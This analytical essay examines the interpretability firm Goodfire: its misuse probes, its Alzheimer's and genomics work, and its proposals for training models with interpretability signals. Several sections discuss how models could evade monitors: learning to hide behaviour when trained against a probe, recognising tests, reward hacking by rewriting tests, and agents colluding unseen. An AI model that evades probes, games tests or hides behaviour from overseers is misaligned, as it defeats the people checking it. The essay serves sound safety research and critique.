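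Google DeepMind also uses probes in Gemini. In January 2026, its researchers described probes for detecting attempts to misuse the model for hacking, and said their findings had informed the probes in the versions available to users. They found that existing probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and designed new kinds to handle long inputs. They got the best balance of accuracy and cost by combining probes with LLM judges, which a Baseten customer could also do by sending only flagged sessions to a judge.

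OpenAI published a study in 2024 that extracted concepts from GPT-4. Neuronpedia lists OpenAI's later work on models that it trained to have simpler, more readable circuits. OpenAI also employs the researchers who found that SAE-based probes could be worthwhile. All three companies therefore had the skills to build probes before any of them could have needed to buy one.

### What a vendor adds

If a frontier developer would have built the same monitor three months later, a vendor that sells it one has brought the benefit forward by three months. That may still be worth a lot when a developer releases several powerful models a year, but it is much less than the monitor's full value.

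In-house teams probably leave gaps. Interpretability researchers are scarce, and a developer's own researchers mostly study its own models. An outside company can work on many developers' models, so it can more easily notice a problem that several of them share. Goodfire has worked on Llama, Qwen and Kimi K3, and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the company has repeated its work on debugging training data with models the size of Kimi K3 and GLM. OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers, yet it signed an agreement with Goodfire and explored buying it, which is decent evidence that it wanted something its own staff weren't providing.

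But it might have wanted the people more than the tools. Cammarata and McGrath had both done interpretability research at large developers, and without Goodfire they might be doing similar work at one now. Part of Goodfire's contribution would then be letting them work with several developers and publish what they find, which they might not have been free to do elsewhere.

A vendor can make a bigger difference to a retailer that has no interpretability team. But some of what the retailer needs is free. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs for many open-weight models, made by Alibaba, universities and individual researchers as well as by Goodfire. An engineer who knows which SAE to use, and how to test it on real messages, can do without a vendor. Most retailers don't employ such an engineer, so in practice they are buying expert labour from the vendor.

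This is a problem for the idea that safety will spread through sales. Vendors add the most for customers who couldn't have built the tools themselves, but those customers usually run weaker models whose failures mainly affect the customers themselves. The few developers whose models pose the greatest risks gain the least, because they already have the staff to build their own tools. Baseten's monitor is a partial exception, since it lets ordinary companies check a very large model that they could never have studied alone.

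### Does Goodfire publish its methods?

Developers can learn from Goodfire without buying anything from it. Its research page listed 35 pieces of work from September 2024 to mid-June 2026, not counting a summary of one of them. Seventeen were from 2026, compared with sixteen in all of 2025, so the company was publishing faster even as it became more commercial. The list includes *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, which explained Goodfire's steering method before Ember launched, and the Rakuten study, which reported that a cheaper model matched Goodfire's own probe.

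Some of this work is directly useful to frontier developers. In May and June 2026, Goodfire published two studies of models that recognise they are being tested, a problem Anthropic had investigated in Mythos. One reports that models look safer in tests when they say they recognise the test. The other proposes a way to monitor this using logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Anthropic or Google DeepMind could use either study without signing a contract with Goodfire or paying it.

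If Goodfire influences the largest developers mostly through its papers, its sales would matter for safety mainly because they help pay for research that donors might not have funded on the same scale. Its research budget and freedom to publish would then matter more for safety than its number of customers.

A count of publications also can't show what a company has kept back. Goodfire has little reason to publish the methods its customers pay most for. Transluce has less to lose by sharing, and Arora and colleagues' method is available to anyone, including Goodfire. Cammarata's essay is an early test of Goodfire's openness. Its most striking figure comes from a preliminary audit, and the companion paper with the technical details had not appeared when the dispute broke out in October. To repeat his count, outside researchers need to know how he judged each pole and, ideally, to see the labels.

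## Does selling interpretability to scientists advance AI safety?

Researchers have no correct answers to check Cammarata's neuron labels against, so they can argue indefinitely about which labels are right. Claims about a model of human DNA are easier to settle, because biologists can test them on new patients. Goodfire has worked on such models since early 2025, with partners including the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that does biology research, and Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases.

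Goodfire's *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, an early version of its home page, described the company's mission as solving "the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems". Work on Alzheimer's disease could serve that mission if it produced methods, money or skills that made language models safer, but there is little public evidence that it has done so.

### What a model of DNA might contain

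Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so somebody already knew most of what they contain, whereas a model trained on DNA learns from sequences with no human author. Arc trained Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from every domain of life (Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues, 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). A person reading ten letters a second would need about 28,500 years to read them all.

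During training, the model learns to predict each letter from the ones before it. Some positions in a gene hardly vary between species, because organisms with a different letter there tended to die out. Learning this pattern improves the model's predictions and gives it information about which changes do harm. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations, including some in the cancer gene BRCA1, without extra training for the task. Similarly, a model that has learned to propose stable crystals must contain some information about what makes a crystal stable.

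That information is hard to extract. A user can ask a language model to explain its output, though the explanation may be unreliable, but Evo 2 takes in and returns only DNA. Researchers can use an SAE to look for patterns that nobody suspected, but a feature that responds to something biologists have never described may look like noise. The easiest discoveries will therefore probably be new uses for familiar quantities.

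Goodfire's best-known finding about Evo 2 is a rediscovery. In August 2025, Goodfire reported that the model's activations reflect the tree of life, the branching pattern of descent that connects all species. Balsam argued in The Cognitive Revolution that mutations are random but their survival isn't, so a model that learns to predict genomes should learn something about evolution. But related species also have similar DNA, so a model could place them close together for that reason alone. Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu said in Goodfire's funding announcement, carried by SVDaily, that Goodfire's tools had extracted "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, but he didn't say which.

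### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The work with Prima Mente went further by producing a claim that biologists hadn't already made. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Some fragments carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA and methylation data. It then trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

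The Alzheimer's classifier worked about as well as leading tests based on blood proteins, according to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. But Prima Mente didn't know which signals it relied on. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* explains that Prima Mente had to choose which of thousands of candidates to study in the laboratory. Drug companies have a similar reason to pay for explanations. IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* notes that they are reluctant to risk millions on a molecule without understanding why it looks promising.

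Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team and began with probes. Pleiades' last layer accurately encoded each fragment's length and methylation level, but carried less information about its position in the genome. To find out which of this information the classifier used, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the classifier's output would change if a feature became slightly stronger or weaker. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

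Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect disease, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and a piece wound around one spool, with its connecting stretch, is about 167 letters long. An excess of shorter pieces may mean cells are packing or breaking up their DNA abnormally.

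To test the idea, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures, such as the average length, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. With so many candidates and only 81 people, some will separate patients from healthy people by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the group and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90. A candidate that fits these 81 people by luck could still be kept, because every resample draws on the same people. The important test was therefore on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA.

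Goodfire measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
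| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease, since its interval stays above 0.5. But the intervals for length and methylation overlap heavily, so the test doesn't establish that length is the better signal. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.08.

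The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it doesn't just detect any brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a quirk of how the samples were collected, and that only experiments can establish a biological cause. In January 2026, it said tests on larger groups were under way, but its list of research to mid-June included no follow-up. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* sales page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many tasks). That claim is premature because the signal was tested on 25 people.

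### Mayo Clinic and Radical AI

Goodfire announced a collaboration with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, in September 2025. Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, according to Goodfire. Their main published result is a probe trained on Evo 2's activations to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that the probe scored an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database. Experts had already classified those variants, and they may be easier to predict than the roughly 2 million whose effects are uncertain. Doctors most need help with the uncertain ones.

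The team also trained probes for known biological functions, measured how each variant changed their predictions, and had a language model write an explanation. An LLM judge gave these explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2. The method can find only mechanisms that biologists already know. Goodfire released the predictions for free. The paper was still under peer review in April 2026.

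Radical AI, a company that designs materials with AI and robotic laboratories, became a Goodfire partner in July 2025 and wanted new semiconductors with a particular electrical property. The companies used MatterGen, a model that refines random noise step by step into a proposed crystal. In Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, a probe uses the model's activations during this process to predict the finished crystal's properties. The system accepts steps that improve the prediction and usually rejects those that make it much worse. This produced about 30% more candidates that were stable, new and in the target range. The candidates were evaluated with software, and Goodfire didn't report that anyone had made one in a laboratory.

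### How this work could serve safety

Goodfire can argue that revenue from scientific customers pays for safety research. This argument's strength depends on whether money or people are scarcer. Suppose a customer pays $1 million for a project that occupies two researchers for a year, and each researcher costs $400,000. The remaining $200,000 would pay for half a year of one person's safety research. If Goodfire could have found investors to pay the original two, having them work directly on safety would have been better. Goodfire has plenty of money in a field short of researchers, so the revenue argument is weaker for Goodfire than for a poorer organisation.

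The second argument, that scientists can check a method's answers, is better. If an SAE appears to show that a language model is planning to deceive its developer, the developer may have no independent way to check. Biologists already know roughly how species are related and which variants in ClinVar cause disease, so they can tell when an interpretability method gives wrong answers. If a method fails on DNA, there would be less reason to trust it to detect deception.

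But the Alzheimer's study mostly checked the biology. The simple classifier showed that fragment length helps identify patients, which could be true even if Pleiades relied on something else. The evidence about what Pleiades relied on came from the SAE and gradient attribution, the methods that the comparison was supposed to test. The researchers also removed the main signals from the model to look for weaker ones, which is a more direct test of the explanation.

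Working on customers' models also gives Goodfire's staff practice. Its researchers have worked inside Prima Mente on an unfamiliar model with messy data, and an assessment inside a large AI developer requires many of the same skills.

Some scientific models are also dangerous, because a model that designs useful proteins might help someone design a harmful one. The Cognitive Revolution reports that a one-day Goodfire hackathon, run on Silico, produced classifiers that detect biological risks in protein models. The event also produced a way to steer a model towards proteins that bind better, which could help to make medicines but is the sort of capability the classifiers are meant to guard.

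### Where the comparison with language models fails

A scientist can make a discovery by finding just one of ten real signals, but a safety assessor who misses one of the ten ways a model misbehaves may approve a dangerous system. Goodfire calls its approach to the Alzheimer's work "hypothesis triage", which means using a model to decide what to test first. Triage doesn't need a complete explanation, so success at it is weak evidence that the same tools can rule out deception.

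There is also no reason to expect Pleiades to behave differently when someone examines it. It doesn't write answers to please a user, and Prima Mente didn't train it against a monitor. Language models can recognise tests, and training can change how they represent a concept so that a probe misses it. An SAE that works well on Pleiades hasn't been tested against either problem.

Both kinds of model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. A disease classifier might rely on how a clinic stored its samples, and a coding agent might pass its tests by rewriting them. In November 2026, Goodfire announced a training technique aimed at both problems. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that it reduced cheating in small language models and discouraged medical-image models from relying on misleading clues. This is the best public evidence that scientific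 and safety work overlap, but it doesn't show that the safety work depended on the medical work.

### Have methods moved from biology to language models?

The clearest transfer was from language models to biology. Goodfire says it trained its SAEs for Evo 2 with techniques it had developed on language models.

The best candidate for a transfer back is a method for combining activations from a long sequence. A gene can be thousands of letters long, and the usual approach is to average the activations over all of them. This loses information about which features were active together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* proposes averaging the products of features instead. If *xₜ* is the activation vector at position *t* and *T* is the length of the sequence, the two summaries are

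mean = (1/*T*) Σ *xₜ*  and  *C* = (1/*T*) Σ *xₜxₜ*ᵀ

Suppose a coding agent's activations include one feature for editing a file and another for test files. In each of two four-token passages, each feature has strength 1 at one token and 0 at the others, so its average is 1/4. In the first passage, both features are active at the same token, perhaps because the agent is rewriting a test. In the second, they are active at different tokens, perhaps because the agent edits the program and then reads a test. The average product of the two features is 1/4 in the first passage and 0 in the second, so a probe that uses this product could tell the passages apart.

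On one set of genomic measurements, a probe using the method explained 53% more of the variation than one using ordinary averaging. The method might also help with the long inputs on which Google DeepMind's early probes failed. Goodfire says it suits other kinds of sequence, but the tests published with that claim all used genomic data. ching-goodfire later applied it to a protein model in *MAPS*.

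Another possibility is a method for labelling features that starts with a concept and looks for features that match it. Mukherjee praised the method in a post on the Evo 2 paper and thought it deserved attention outside biology. But Ember, which launched two months before Goodfire published its work on Evo 2, already let customers find features by contrasting two sets of chats.

The origin of Goodfire's recent research on geometry is harder to trace. The company found curved structures in Evo 2 and Pleiades before it published a series on such structures in 2026, but *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which opened the series, cites work from 2023 on how language models represent numbers. Balsam says that following the curves makes steering work better. Work on biology may have encouraged the idea, but it doesn't seem to have been the source.

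### Staff, papers and revenue

Goodfire doesn't publish how it divides its staff or revenue between science and other work. The closest public measure is its list of research. Judging by their titles and contents, six of the 35 pieces published up to mid-June 2026 concern scientific models, including two of the 16 from 2025 and four of the 17 from 2026. The share has roughly doubled, but the numbers are small, and the list leaves out private work for customers.

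The author lists are more informative. The ClinVar study lists thirteen people, including Balsam, which is a large team for such a small field, though some of them may work for Mayo Clinic. Between late April and early June 2026, Goodfire also published four studies of rare failures, undesirable behaviour and test recognition in language models. Santiago Aranguri wrote or co-wrote all four and none of the three scientific studies from that April. Goodfire therefore doesn't seem to have moved its most productive author on these problems to scientific work. But that part of its published safety work depended heavily on one person, while a much larger group worked on genetic variants.

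Goodfire plans to sell more to scientists. When it raised its third round, it said some of the money would go towards partnerships in life sciences as well as AI agents. It advertised for an *Account Executive, Life Sciences* to build that sales effort "from the ground up", so the business was probably still small. It has also offered research grants to life scientists and AI safety researchers.

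Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that "accelerating science is the greatest mitzvah" (Hebrew for a commandment or good deed) and called it the whole reason to build AI. On that view, an Alzheimer's test needs no further justification. But somebody who joined or funded Goodfire to reduce the risks of powerful AI would want to know how it divides its effort between science and safety, and Goodfire has published no figures on this.

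## Does training models with interpretability tools make them safer?

In its work for scientists, Goodfire studies finished models to find out what they have learned. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, wants to use the same tools during training to influence what a model learns. He explained this idea, called intentional design, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay Goodfire published on 5 February 2026, the day it announced its third funding round. If the approach works, a developer could correct a fault while it is forming. Critics think it could also ruin the best means of checking whether the fault is gone.

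### From guess-and-check to steering

McGrath describes today's training as guess-and-check. A developer chooses the data, trains the model, tests it, changes the data and trains again. The developer finds a problem only after paying for the run, and only if somebody thought to test for it. The retailer might fine-tune its model on a year of old chats and learn a month later that the model now apologises in every reply.

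McGrath borrows a distinction from control engineering. A toaster runs for a set time whatever happens to the bread, which is open-loop control. A thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating, which is closed-loop control. He argues that training is mostly open-loop, and that interpretability could supply the measurements needed for closed-loop control.

At each step of training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how changing each parameter would affect the model's error. The result, called the gradient, determines which way the training program moves the parameters. McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Its gradient pushes the model towards both better arithmetic and pirate talk, and ordinary training can't reinforce one without the other.

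An SAE can help to separate them. Suppose a text has *T* tokens. Let *gₜ* be the gradient at the model's activations for token *t*, *dᵢ* the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢₜ* the strength of that feature at that token. Goodfire calculates

*sᵢ* = (1/*T*) Σ *fᵢₜ* (*dᵢ · gₜ*)

A large score means the training step would change that feature a lot, so the labels of the high-scoring features describe what the text would teach. In the pirate example, these labels included arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

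A person could then choose which lessons to keep. McGrath imagines a language model making that choice for every example, guided by a written description of how the finished model should behave. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the later stage when developers shape a model's behaviour, because the model has well-formed features by then. He also hopes that models will need fewer examples, since a comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" contains far more information than a low score.

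Unintended lessons can be much worse than pirate talk. McGrath cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in general. But his essay is mainly an agenda. He mentions algorithms for choosing between lessons but doesn't set one out in full, and he says current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviours. Goodfire has since published two methods in enough detail to examine.

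### Probes as rewards

Goodfire's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, aims to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Arithmetic answers are easy to score, but a long answer about medieval law takes much more work because someone has to look up every claim.

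In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out each factual claim in Gemma's answers and checked it by searching the web. The researchers used the results to train two probes, one to find where claims begin and end and another to estimate the chance that a claim is false.

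When the second probe flagged a claim, the researchers showed the claim to Gemma in a separate prompt. Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a short passage doing so. Two more probes, also trained to imitate Gemini's verdicts, then scored the passage, one for retractions and the other for corrections. The reward was

reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score

The original Gemma, used as an LLM judge, scored the first two terms, readability and relevance. Multiplying the terms makes it harder to earn a high reward with nonsense that the probe happens to score highly. For example, a sensible correction that scored 0.9 for readability, 0.8 for relevance and 0.7 on the probe would earn about 0.50. A garbled one with the same relevance score, but 0.1 for readability and 0.95 on the probe, would earn less than 0.08. The researchers also pushed Gemma towards a ratio of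 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it.

They estimated that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. The rewards actually cost $3,818 to compute, hence Goodfire's claim that the method is about 90 times cheaper. That figure appears to leave out the one-off cost of paying Gemini to label the examples. The comparison is also with an unusually expensive judge, although a cheap one did worse than the probes. Choosing the best of 256 attempts by Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings of its passages gave results nearly 15 percentage points worse than choosing by the probes. As with Rakuten's filter, the small model's activations contained information that was missing from its written answers.

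### How much of the improvement came from training?

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. That figure includes the effects of running the probes alongside the trained model and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Prasad and colleagues divided the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by default | 10 |
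| Repairs inserted into an answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Repairs correct or withdraw the false claims themselves | 13 |

A customer who ran the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted repairs, reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so more than half of the benefit may have been available without any reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Our Series B* told investors and customers that the company had halved hallucinations with "interpretability-informed training". That fairly describes the whole system, but most of the gain came from monitoring the model and interrupting it as it wrote.

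The researchers sensibly checked whether the trained model was avoiding false claims by saying less. It made 63.4 claims per answer on average, against 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Inserting repairs did reduce the number of claims, by about 7% to 59.1 per answer.

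The probes also missed many of the trained model's false claims, catching 56% in one breakdown. Gemma corrected 22% of the flagged claims, properly withdrew 36%, and mishandled the other 42%. Of every 100 false claims, the probes therefore missed 44, and the model failed to repair about 24 more after a warning. A reader who saw the repairs might reasonably assume that the rest of the answer was sound.

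### Which copy of the model the probe reads

During training, the reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the model being trained (the "student"). This is the most important choice in the design.

If the probes had read the student's own activations and backpropagation had passed through them, the gradients would have given the exact changes needed to move the pattern for "this claim is false" to where the probes would miss it. The student would then have gone on making false claims. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 interview with Balsam and McGrath, McGrath said that this is almost trivial for a model to do and called training this way an "extremely bad idea".

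Because the copy is frozen, its activations depend only on the words the student writes. The student gets a single score for each attempt and no information about how the probe works. It can raise the score only by writing something different, and the researchers bet that writing good repairs would be easier than finding text that fools the probe.

The approach seems to have worked in this case. McGrath said that when training went on too long, the student became incoherent before it began to fool the probes. The probes also selected equally good repairs whether they read the frozen copy or the student, although the researchers tested this on only one training run. They acknowledge that further training might change the result.

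The researchers never used the probe that detects false claims as a reward. They rewarded Gemma for repairing flagged claims, not for avoiding flags, so they had good reason to expect that probe to keep working. The experiment therefore provides limited evidence about safety, and little about the effects of training a model to avoid an alarm.

Using a frozen copy protects the probe, but it also loses much of what makes interpretability valuable. The copy shows how the original model interprets the student's words, but not what the student computed while choosing them. This works for facts, because the original Gemma has roughly the same knowledge as the student. But if a model had learned during training to mislead its users with plausible text, a probe on the frozen copy might not detect this.

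### Predicting what the data will teach

The other method, which Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* introduced in June 2026, examines the model before training starts. It applies to preference data, pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers commonly use these pairs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other.

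The retailer could collect 1,000 pairs of replies in which its staff chose the friendlier one. Suppose the "home address" feature is active in 300 of the chosen replies and 100 of the rejected ones, because friendly staff like to write "We'll have it at 14 Elm Road by Friday!" This difference suggests that training on the pairs would unintentionally teach the model to repeat addresses. The retailer could then review and remove the replies containing addresses, or penalise the feature during training.

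Goodfire's method does this across all of a model's features, groups the surprising results, and traces each one to the examples responsible. The researchers tested it mostly on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs behind the Olmo models, and on several Llama models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² of 0.9).

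Most importantly, DPO on this data made models noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests. In some pairs, the preferred response went along with a fictional framing, such as a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer, while the rejected one refused. A model trained on these pairs would help a supposed novelist with an illegal gun modification that it had declined to describe before training. Goodfire says that models trained on the corrected data kept the gain in general performance without becoming less safe.

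That is the best evidence so far that intentional design can make a model safer. The people who built Dolci were trying to make a good model and would presumably have fixed the problem if they had known. A developer who found the same problem with the tool would have a specific list of examples to remove, which is the kind of change in practice that interpretability companies promise.

Other problems were easier to find than to fix. After DPO, the models invented many more web links when people asked for help on sensitive topics, and Goodfire's corrections only partly reduced this. The models also learned to praise people who sent them nonsensical physics theories. General tests for flattery had shown almost no change because the models did this only in that narrow setting, and Goodfire couldn't fully remove the behavior. Another group of examples taught models to write enthusiastically about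 characters whose flatulence kills fish, a behavior few developers would think to test for.

The physics case also suggests that the R² of 0.9 could hide bad predictions for a few rare behaviours, which may matter most for safety. To validate the method, Goodfire planted references to goblins in the data, which made a model mention goblins in about half of its responses, and then found and removed the cause. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and the effect was easy to notice. A harder test would be to have one team hide a rare fault and a different team try to find it.

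Outsiders can repeat the work on Olmo. Ai2, the nonprofit that develops it, publishes the data and the intermediate versions of its models, so Goodfire could change one part of the training and compare the result with the official version. The largest AI companies don't publish their preference data, so only they and people they give access to can check it this way.

### Why critics object to training on a detector

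The day after McGrath's essay appeared, Benson (2026) asked on LessWrong, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, whether the essay described "The Most Forbidden Technique". Zvi Mowshowitz uses that name for training a model against the signal its developers rely on to detect bad behaviour. Benson worried that training pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

Training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool less useful for checking that model. A developer can check a model by watching its behaviour or by looking at its activations. Training has already shaped the behaviour, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The activations are more trustworthy because nobody has trained the model to make them look good. Once a developer does so, a clean result might mean that the model is honest or that it has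 learned to look honest, and the developer would have no obvious way to tell which. According to The Cognitive Revolution, studies at OpenAI and FAR.AI found that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it.

Critics on the forum also defended the guess-and-check approach that McGrath wants to replace. One argued that it is among the best assurances developers have that nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good. If developers inspect the internals only after training, the model has had no chance to adapt to inspection.

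Benson wasn't sure that the objection applied to Goodfire, because choosing among the parts of a gradient is different from punishing a model whenever a probe fires. A reply said the difference would matter only if researchers could correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, it said, the model would learn the unwanted lesson through the parts they didn't understand. This is a serious problem for methods built on SAEs, which always leave something out. If an SAE's features accounted for 95% of each gradient, a developer would still be training on the other 5% at every step without knowing what it contained.

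A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* suggested that the human brain does something similar to training on interpretability, because particular patterns in what a person has learned about the world can trigger reward. They said human compassion survives this quite well. They concluded that there are good and bad ways to connect a model's internals to its rewards, and that someone needs a theory to tell them apart, though they thought it would probably look quite different from Goodfire's work.

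### What a falling probe score can hide

Suppose the retailer has a probe for false claims and trains its model to set it off less often. It tests the model on the same 1,000 questions before and after. Before training, 200 replies contain a false claim and the probe catches 90% of them, so it raises 180 alarms. After training, it raises 54, a fall of 70%. (All these numbers are invented, and for simplicity the probe never raises a false alarm.) The number of alarms is

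alarms = false replies × share the probe catches

so a fall can come from either term. Each of the last three rows in the table would produce the same 54 alarms.

| | False replies | Share caught | Alarms | False replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| The model improved | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| The probe stopped working | 200 | 27% | 54 | 146 |
| Some of both | 120 | 45% | 54 | 66 |

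The case in the last row is probably the most dangerous in practice. The model really has improved, so the retailer's staff would notice fewer complaints and have good reason to trust the probe. But the number of false replies that nobody catches has risen from 20 to 66.

The retailer can tell these cases apart by checking the replies that raised no alarm, using a method that wasn't used in training. Staff could compare a random 200 of these 946 replies with the order records. They would expect to find about 1 false reply if the model had improved, 31 if the probe had failed, and 14 if both had happened. Counting alarms again, or running the same probe on replies to new questions, wouldn't help.

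Prasad and colleagues had a check of this kind, because Gemini could look up the claims. The check wasn't completely independent, since Gemini had also produced the labels used to train the probes. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the mistake and Gemini's check would miss it. The researchers tried to guard against this by auditing the labels by hand.

Hallucination is one of the safest behaviours to experiment on because a model's statements can be checked against outside sources. A web search can show that a statement is false, but not whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. Evidence of deception may exist only inside the model, which makes a deception probe more valuable but also harder to check after it has been used in training.

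### Goodfire's replies

McGrath's main answer is a principle he calls "not fighting backprop". To stop a model from talking like a pirate, a developer might delete the part of each gradient that pushes it toward pirate talk. McGrath says this fails because the data still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns it another way, perhaps through a later layer. A good method has to change what the data rewards.

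His favourite example is inoculation prompting. Suppose a training exercise accidentally rewards a coding agent for cheating. If the instructions forbid cheating, or merely imply that it is wrong, each reward also teaches the agent to ignore instructions. If they say that cheating is allowed this time, an agent that cheats is following instructions, so the reward does less to teach it to disobey. The example illustrates the principle well, but it only changes the wording of the instructions and uses no interpretability. It also doesn't address the objection about the parts of a model that researchers can't read.

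Goodfire addresses the loss of an independent check more directly by proposing to use some interpretability tools in training and reserve others for testing. This split is practical because a tool in the training loop has to use little compute, whereas a developer can examine the finished model slowly and thoroughly before release. For example, SAEs might guide the training, and AI agents could then search the finished model for problems.

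McGrath admits the main weakness: the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others too. The separation would also weaken with use. If a model failed the final examination and the developer retrained it until it passed, the examination would have become part of the training.

McGrath doesn't think the methods are ready for the most powerful models. Anthropic plans to use interpretability as its final test, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't want to disrupt that plan. Before using intentional design in a frontier training run, he would want auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and another tries to find it. These would test whether outsiders could still catch problems after such training.

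Balsam has been more specific about what to avoid. In a later interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he gave these examples:

- Developers shouldn't reward a group of cooperating AI agents jointly. He thought this could teach them to work together in ways that people can't see, and speculated that it had caused the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.
- They shouldn't yet use methods like Goodfire's on properties that are critical to alignment, such as deception, because nobody knows whether they would hold up under heavy pressure.
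- They shouldn't leave any such method running without studying what it does to the model.

He rejected a general ban. He said Goodfire's own results were mixed, with models evading the probe in some setups but not in others. Methods that work with DPO might fail in a long reinforcement learning run. He considered this a reason to do more experiments. He also argued that developers will have to shape training somehow, because no training recipe will reliably produce a well-behaved model by itself. If future models keep learning while people use them, monitoring a fixed version won't be enough.

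This is a reasonable case for research on small models where the truth can be measured, which is mostly what Goodfire has published. It is a weaker case for selling the tools. Goodfire is adding its data methods to Silico, and customers may not share Balsam's caution. Goodfire applies its own safeguards there, including limits on what people can do to large models, but a rule against training on deception is hard to enforce when a customer can describe the same target as "confusing answers".

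Balsam also pointed out that Goodfire sells monitoring, so it would damage its own product if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. That incentive is real, but it depends on customers noticing the damage. The retailer whose alarms fell from 180 to 54 would probably be pleased with the drop and might renew its contract.

Of the two methods, data debugging gives critics less to worry about. Goodfire reads a fixed model, and the developer can act on the result by deleting examples, so the new model isn't rewarded for looking good. Balsam says filtering the data and adjusting the rewards worked about equally well, with about as many side effects. If that holds more widely, a developer with enough data should normally filter it and leave the detector out of the reward. The protection isn't complete, because a developer that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the cleanest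 features is also selecting for clean features, but choosing among ten versions puts much less pressure on a detector than billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

McGrath acknowledged in the earlier interview that Goodfire was holding back some of its methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it could abandon them if they proved dangerous. The second reason is a good one. But McGrath also writes in his essay that modified ways of training against a probe have "held up under substantial training pressure", and outsiders can test that claim only for the methods Goodfire has released.

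### Was this the plan from the start?

Goodfire was talking about "designing" AI by March 2025, and some of the idea is older. Its early home page was titled "Understand + Edit + Interpret AI" and invited anyone training or fine-tuning a model to get in touch. Ho wrote in a July 2025 essay that Goodfire wanted tools to trace bad behaviour back to parts of a model and to its training data, which is close to data debugging. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with Ho, predicted that interpretability would guide the choice of training data and turn AI development from "witchcraft" into intentional engineering.

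Intentional design fits what Goodfire's founders said they wanted. The company hoped to solve the alignment problem, so it was likely to try to change models as well as inspect them. The safety case for data debugging is also stronger than any Goodfire made for Ember.

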